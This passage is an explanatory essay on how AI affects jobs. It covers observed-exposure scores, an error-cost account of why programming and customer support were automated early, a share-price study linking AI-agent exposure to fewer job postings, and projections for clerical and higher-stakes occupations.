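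Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced a measure called *observed exposure*, which aims to be closer to actual practice. A task counts only if a language model could in theory at least double the speed of doing it and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use counts in full, and use in which a person works with the AI counts half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If a clerk spends 50 percent of her day on tasks that AI does alone, 30 percent on tasks where it helps, and the rest on tasks done without AI, her job's observed exposure is 50 percent plus half of 30 percent, or 65 percent.

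Computer programmers have the highest AI coverage, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers have 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, have no coverage. Even in the jobs that use AI most, actual use falls far short of what is possible. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematics, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33 percent.

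The economists give an example of a task in this gap. An earlier, theoretical measure rated authorising a prescription refill and informing the pharmacy as fully exposed, yet they never saw anyone use Claude for it. We would expect this if firms kept AI away from tasks where errors are serious, since a mistake with a prescription can injure someone. But legal limits or the lack of a connection to the pharmacy's software would also explain it, and this is only one example.

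### Why programming came early

Programming fits the error-cost rule poorly. A bug can take down a bank's website, yet programmers hand AI more of their work than almost anyone else. The usual explanation is that they can test the result.

Suppose a bug that reaches users costs a firm $10,000. An AI makes a faulty change to the code 10 percent of the time and a programmer 5 percent, but tests catch 99 percent of the faults from either. The AI's extra bugs cost the firm $5 per change, far less than the cost of the programmer's time it saves. Now suppose a wrong answer to a warranty question costs $200 and nobody checks the answers. If the AI is wrong 6 percent of the time and a support worker 3 percent, the AI's extra errors cost $6 per request. That is more than the $5 per request the AI would save in the earlier invented example, even if it settled every request. The firm should automate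 the programming and keep people on the warranty questions, even though a bug costs fifty times as much as a wrong answer.

Programming fits the error-cost rule once the break-even formula uses the error rate *after* checking. Programmers can also undo a bad change in minutes, which reduces the harm from bugs that get through. But tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so code with a security hole may pass all of them.

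The early spread of AI in customer support is harder to explain by how easily answers can be checked, because customers often can't tell whether an answer is right. It makes sense only if errors do little harm or mainly harm someone other than the firm. Easy checking and limited harm to the firm each explain only one of the two occupations at the top of Anthropic's list.

Programming may also rank high partly because programmers took up AI first, which puts them near the top of any measure based on usage. When economists at Northwestern University recalculated exposure to reflect the whole workforce instead of just the people who use AI, customer service and administrative jobs rose to the top, according to *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Michelle Yin, one of the economists, said that AI would affect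 secretaries and clerks most, not computer scientists.

High exposure to AI doesn't determine whether an occupation shrinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists both customer service representatives and web developers as having very high exposure, but projects that the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4 percent by 2035, TechInformed reports. Demand probably explains the difference. Cheap AI can greatly increase the volume of software work, because companies order more websites when they get cheaper. It should raise the number of support requests much less, because few customers want more conversations about a missing parcel.

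### Job postings at firms exposed to AI agents

Exposure to automation may also be better measured by firm than by occupation. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures firms' exposure using share prices. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models, to track the share of text processed when a model ends its reply by calling a tool, as an AI support agent does when it looks up an order. That share rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

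For each listed company, the researchers then estimated

r_t = α + β·F_t + m·M_t + ε_t

Here r_t is the return on the company's shares in week t, F_t is the growth in the use of AI agents that week, M_t is the return on the whole stock market, and ε_t is random variation. A company has a high β if its shares tend to beat the market in weeks when the use of AI agents grows quickly, so β is an estimate of how much investors think AI agents matter to the company. Companies with a higher β were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, which suggests that β reflects a real connection to AI agents.

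Borri and colleagues matched these estimates to 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 companies. When a company's β was one standard deviation higher, its job postings grew by 2.11 percent less over the next six months and 3.20 percent less over nine. This difference is modest, since even a company two standard deviations above the average would have had only about 4 percent fewer postings after six months than it would have had with an average β.

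Investors may have bought shares in companies that were already planning to hire less. To address this possibility, the researchers fixed each company's β just before September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable programming agent. Before the release, job postings had grown at similar rates whatever the β. Over the six months after it, postings grew by 4.73 percent less at companies with a β one standard deviation higher. This weakens the alternative explanation, but other events that autumn may have affected the same companies.

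Postings for entry-level and mid-level jobs grew by 4.54 percent less, while the effect on senior positions was not statistically significant. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed, and advertised wages did not fall. The Stanford payroll study, which used entirely different data, found a similar pattern among young workers.

The study covers all occupations at listed companies, so it doesn't show what happened to support jobs in particular. Its most useful result for predicting what comes next may be that occupational exposure scores, including Anthropic's, did little to predict changes in job postings once the researchers allowed for differences between companies. Companies with equally exposed staff can evidently make very different decisions.

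### Routine work that resembles support

Data entry, scheduling and invoice matching share most of the features that made support an early target for automation. The tasks are repetitive, firms have records of past work to train an AI on, and most mistakes do little harm. Invoice matching means checking that a supplier's bill agrees with the order and with what arrived. An AI that pays $4,100 instead of $1,400 makes a larger error than most support workers will, but the totals won't agree at the end of the month, and the supplier will usually return the difference. If a scheduling error books two people into the same room, one of them can move.

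These tasks are also easier to check than support, so by both rules automation should reach them soon after support. The table compares official projections for support and the most similar occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | −15.9% |
| Bill and account collectors | 160,200 | −10.4% |
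| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | −6.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 376,100 | −5.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% |

Data entry is the only one of these occupations with a steep decline, and language models are only part of the cause. TechInformed attributes the decline to a mix of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. Data entry is also a small occupation, and far more people work as secretaries and bookkeepers. Their jobs include many tasks besides scheduling and matching invoices, which may be why the government expects these occupations to decline slowly.

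Many of these workers would find it hard to recover from losing their jobs. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, sorted occupations by exposure to AI and by how well workers could adapt, based on their age, education and income. The Inquirer reports that many of the most exposed workers, such as software engineers, are well placed to find other work, but customer service workers and secretaries are not. Women hold most of the clerical jobs. Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution, worries that AI will hurt women without degrees the way the loss of factories hurt men without degrees.

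### Work that looks the same but carries higher stakes

Collecting a debt by phone takes much the same skills as answering a question about a bill. The AI looks up the account, explains the balance and offers to spread the payments. But under US law, if a collection agency misleads someone about a debt, that person can win up to $1,000 on top of compensation for any loss, plus legal costs. If one wrong statement in ten led to a $1,000 award, the average error would cost the agency $100 before legal costs, which is more than the $93 break-even in the earlier example. Yet the government expects collectors' jobs to shrink twice as fast as support jobs, so either it sees other causes for the decline or it doesn't think liability will protect those jobs.

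The law may give less protection with benefit claims. A clerk checks a form against a set of rules, as a support worker does with a refund, but if the clerk wrongly refuses a claim for help with the rent, a family may lose its home. The claimant can't go to a competitor and may not know that she can appeal, so wrongful refusals would cost the agency little. If it counted only its own losses, it would worry more about overpaying than about refusing too often. The error-cost rule would then favour early automation of a task where mistakes do some of the worst damage.

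Medical scheduling resembles booking a meeting room, but mistakes can do more harm. The booking system can confirm that a slot is free and that the patient has the right doctor, so it will catch most ordinary mistakes. It can't detect that a patient asking for the next routine appointment has described a symptom that needs attention today. A clinic could let an AI reschedule dental cleanings and pass anyone who mentions a symptom to a person, but the AI would then have to recognise the symptom, which requires medical judgement.
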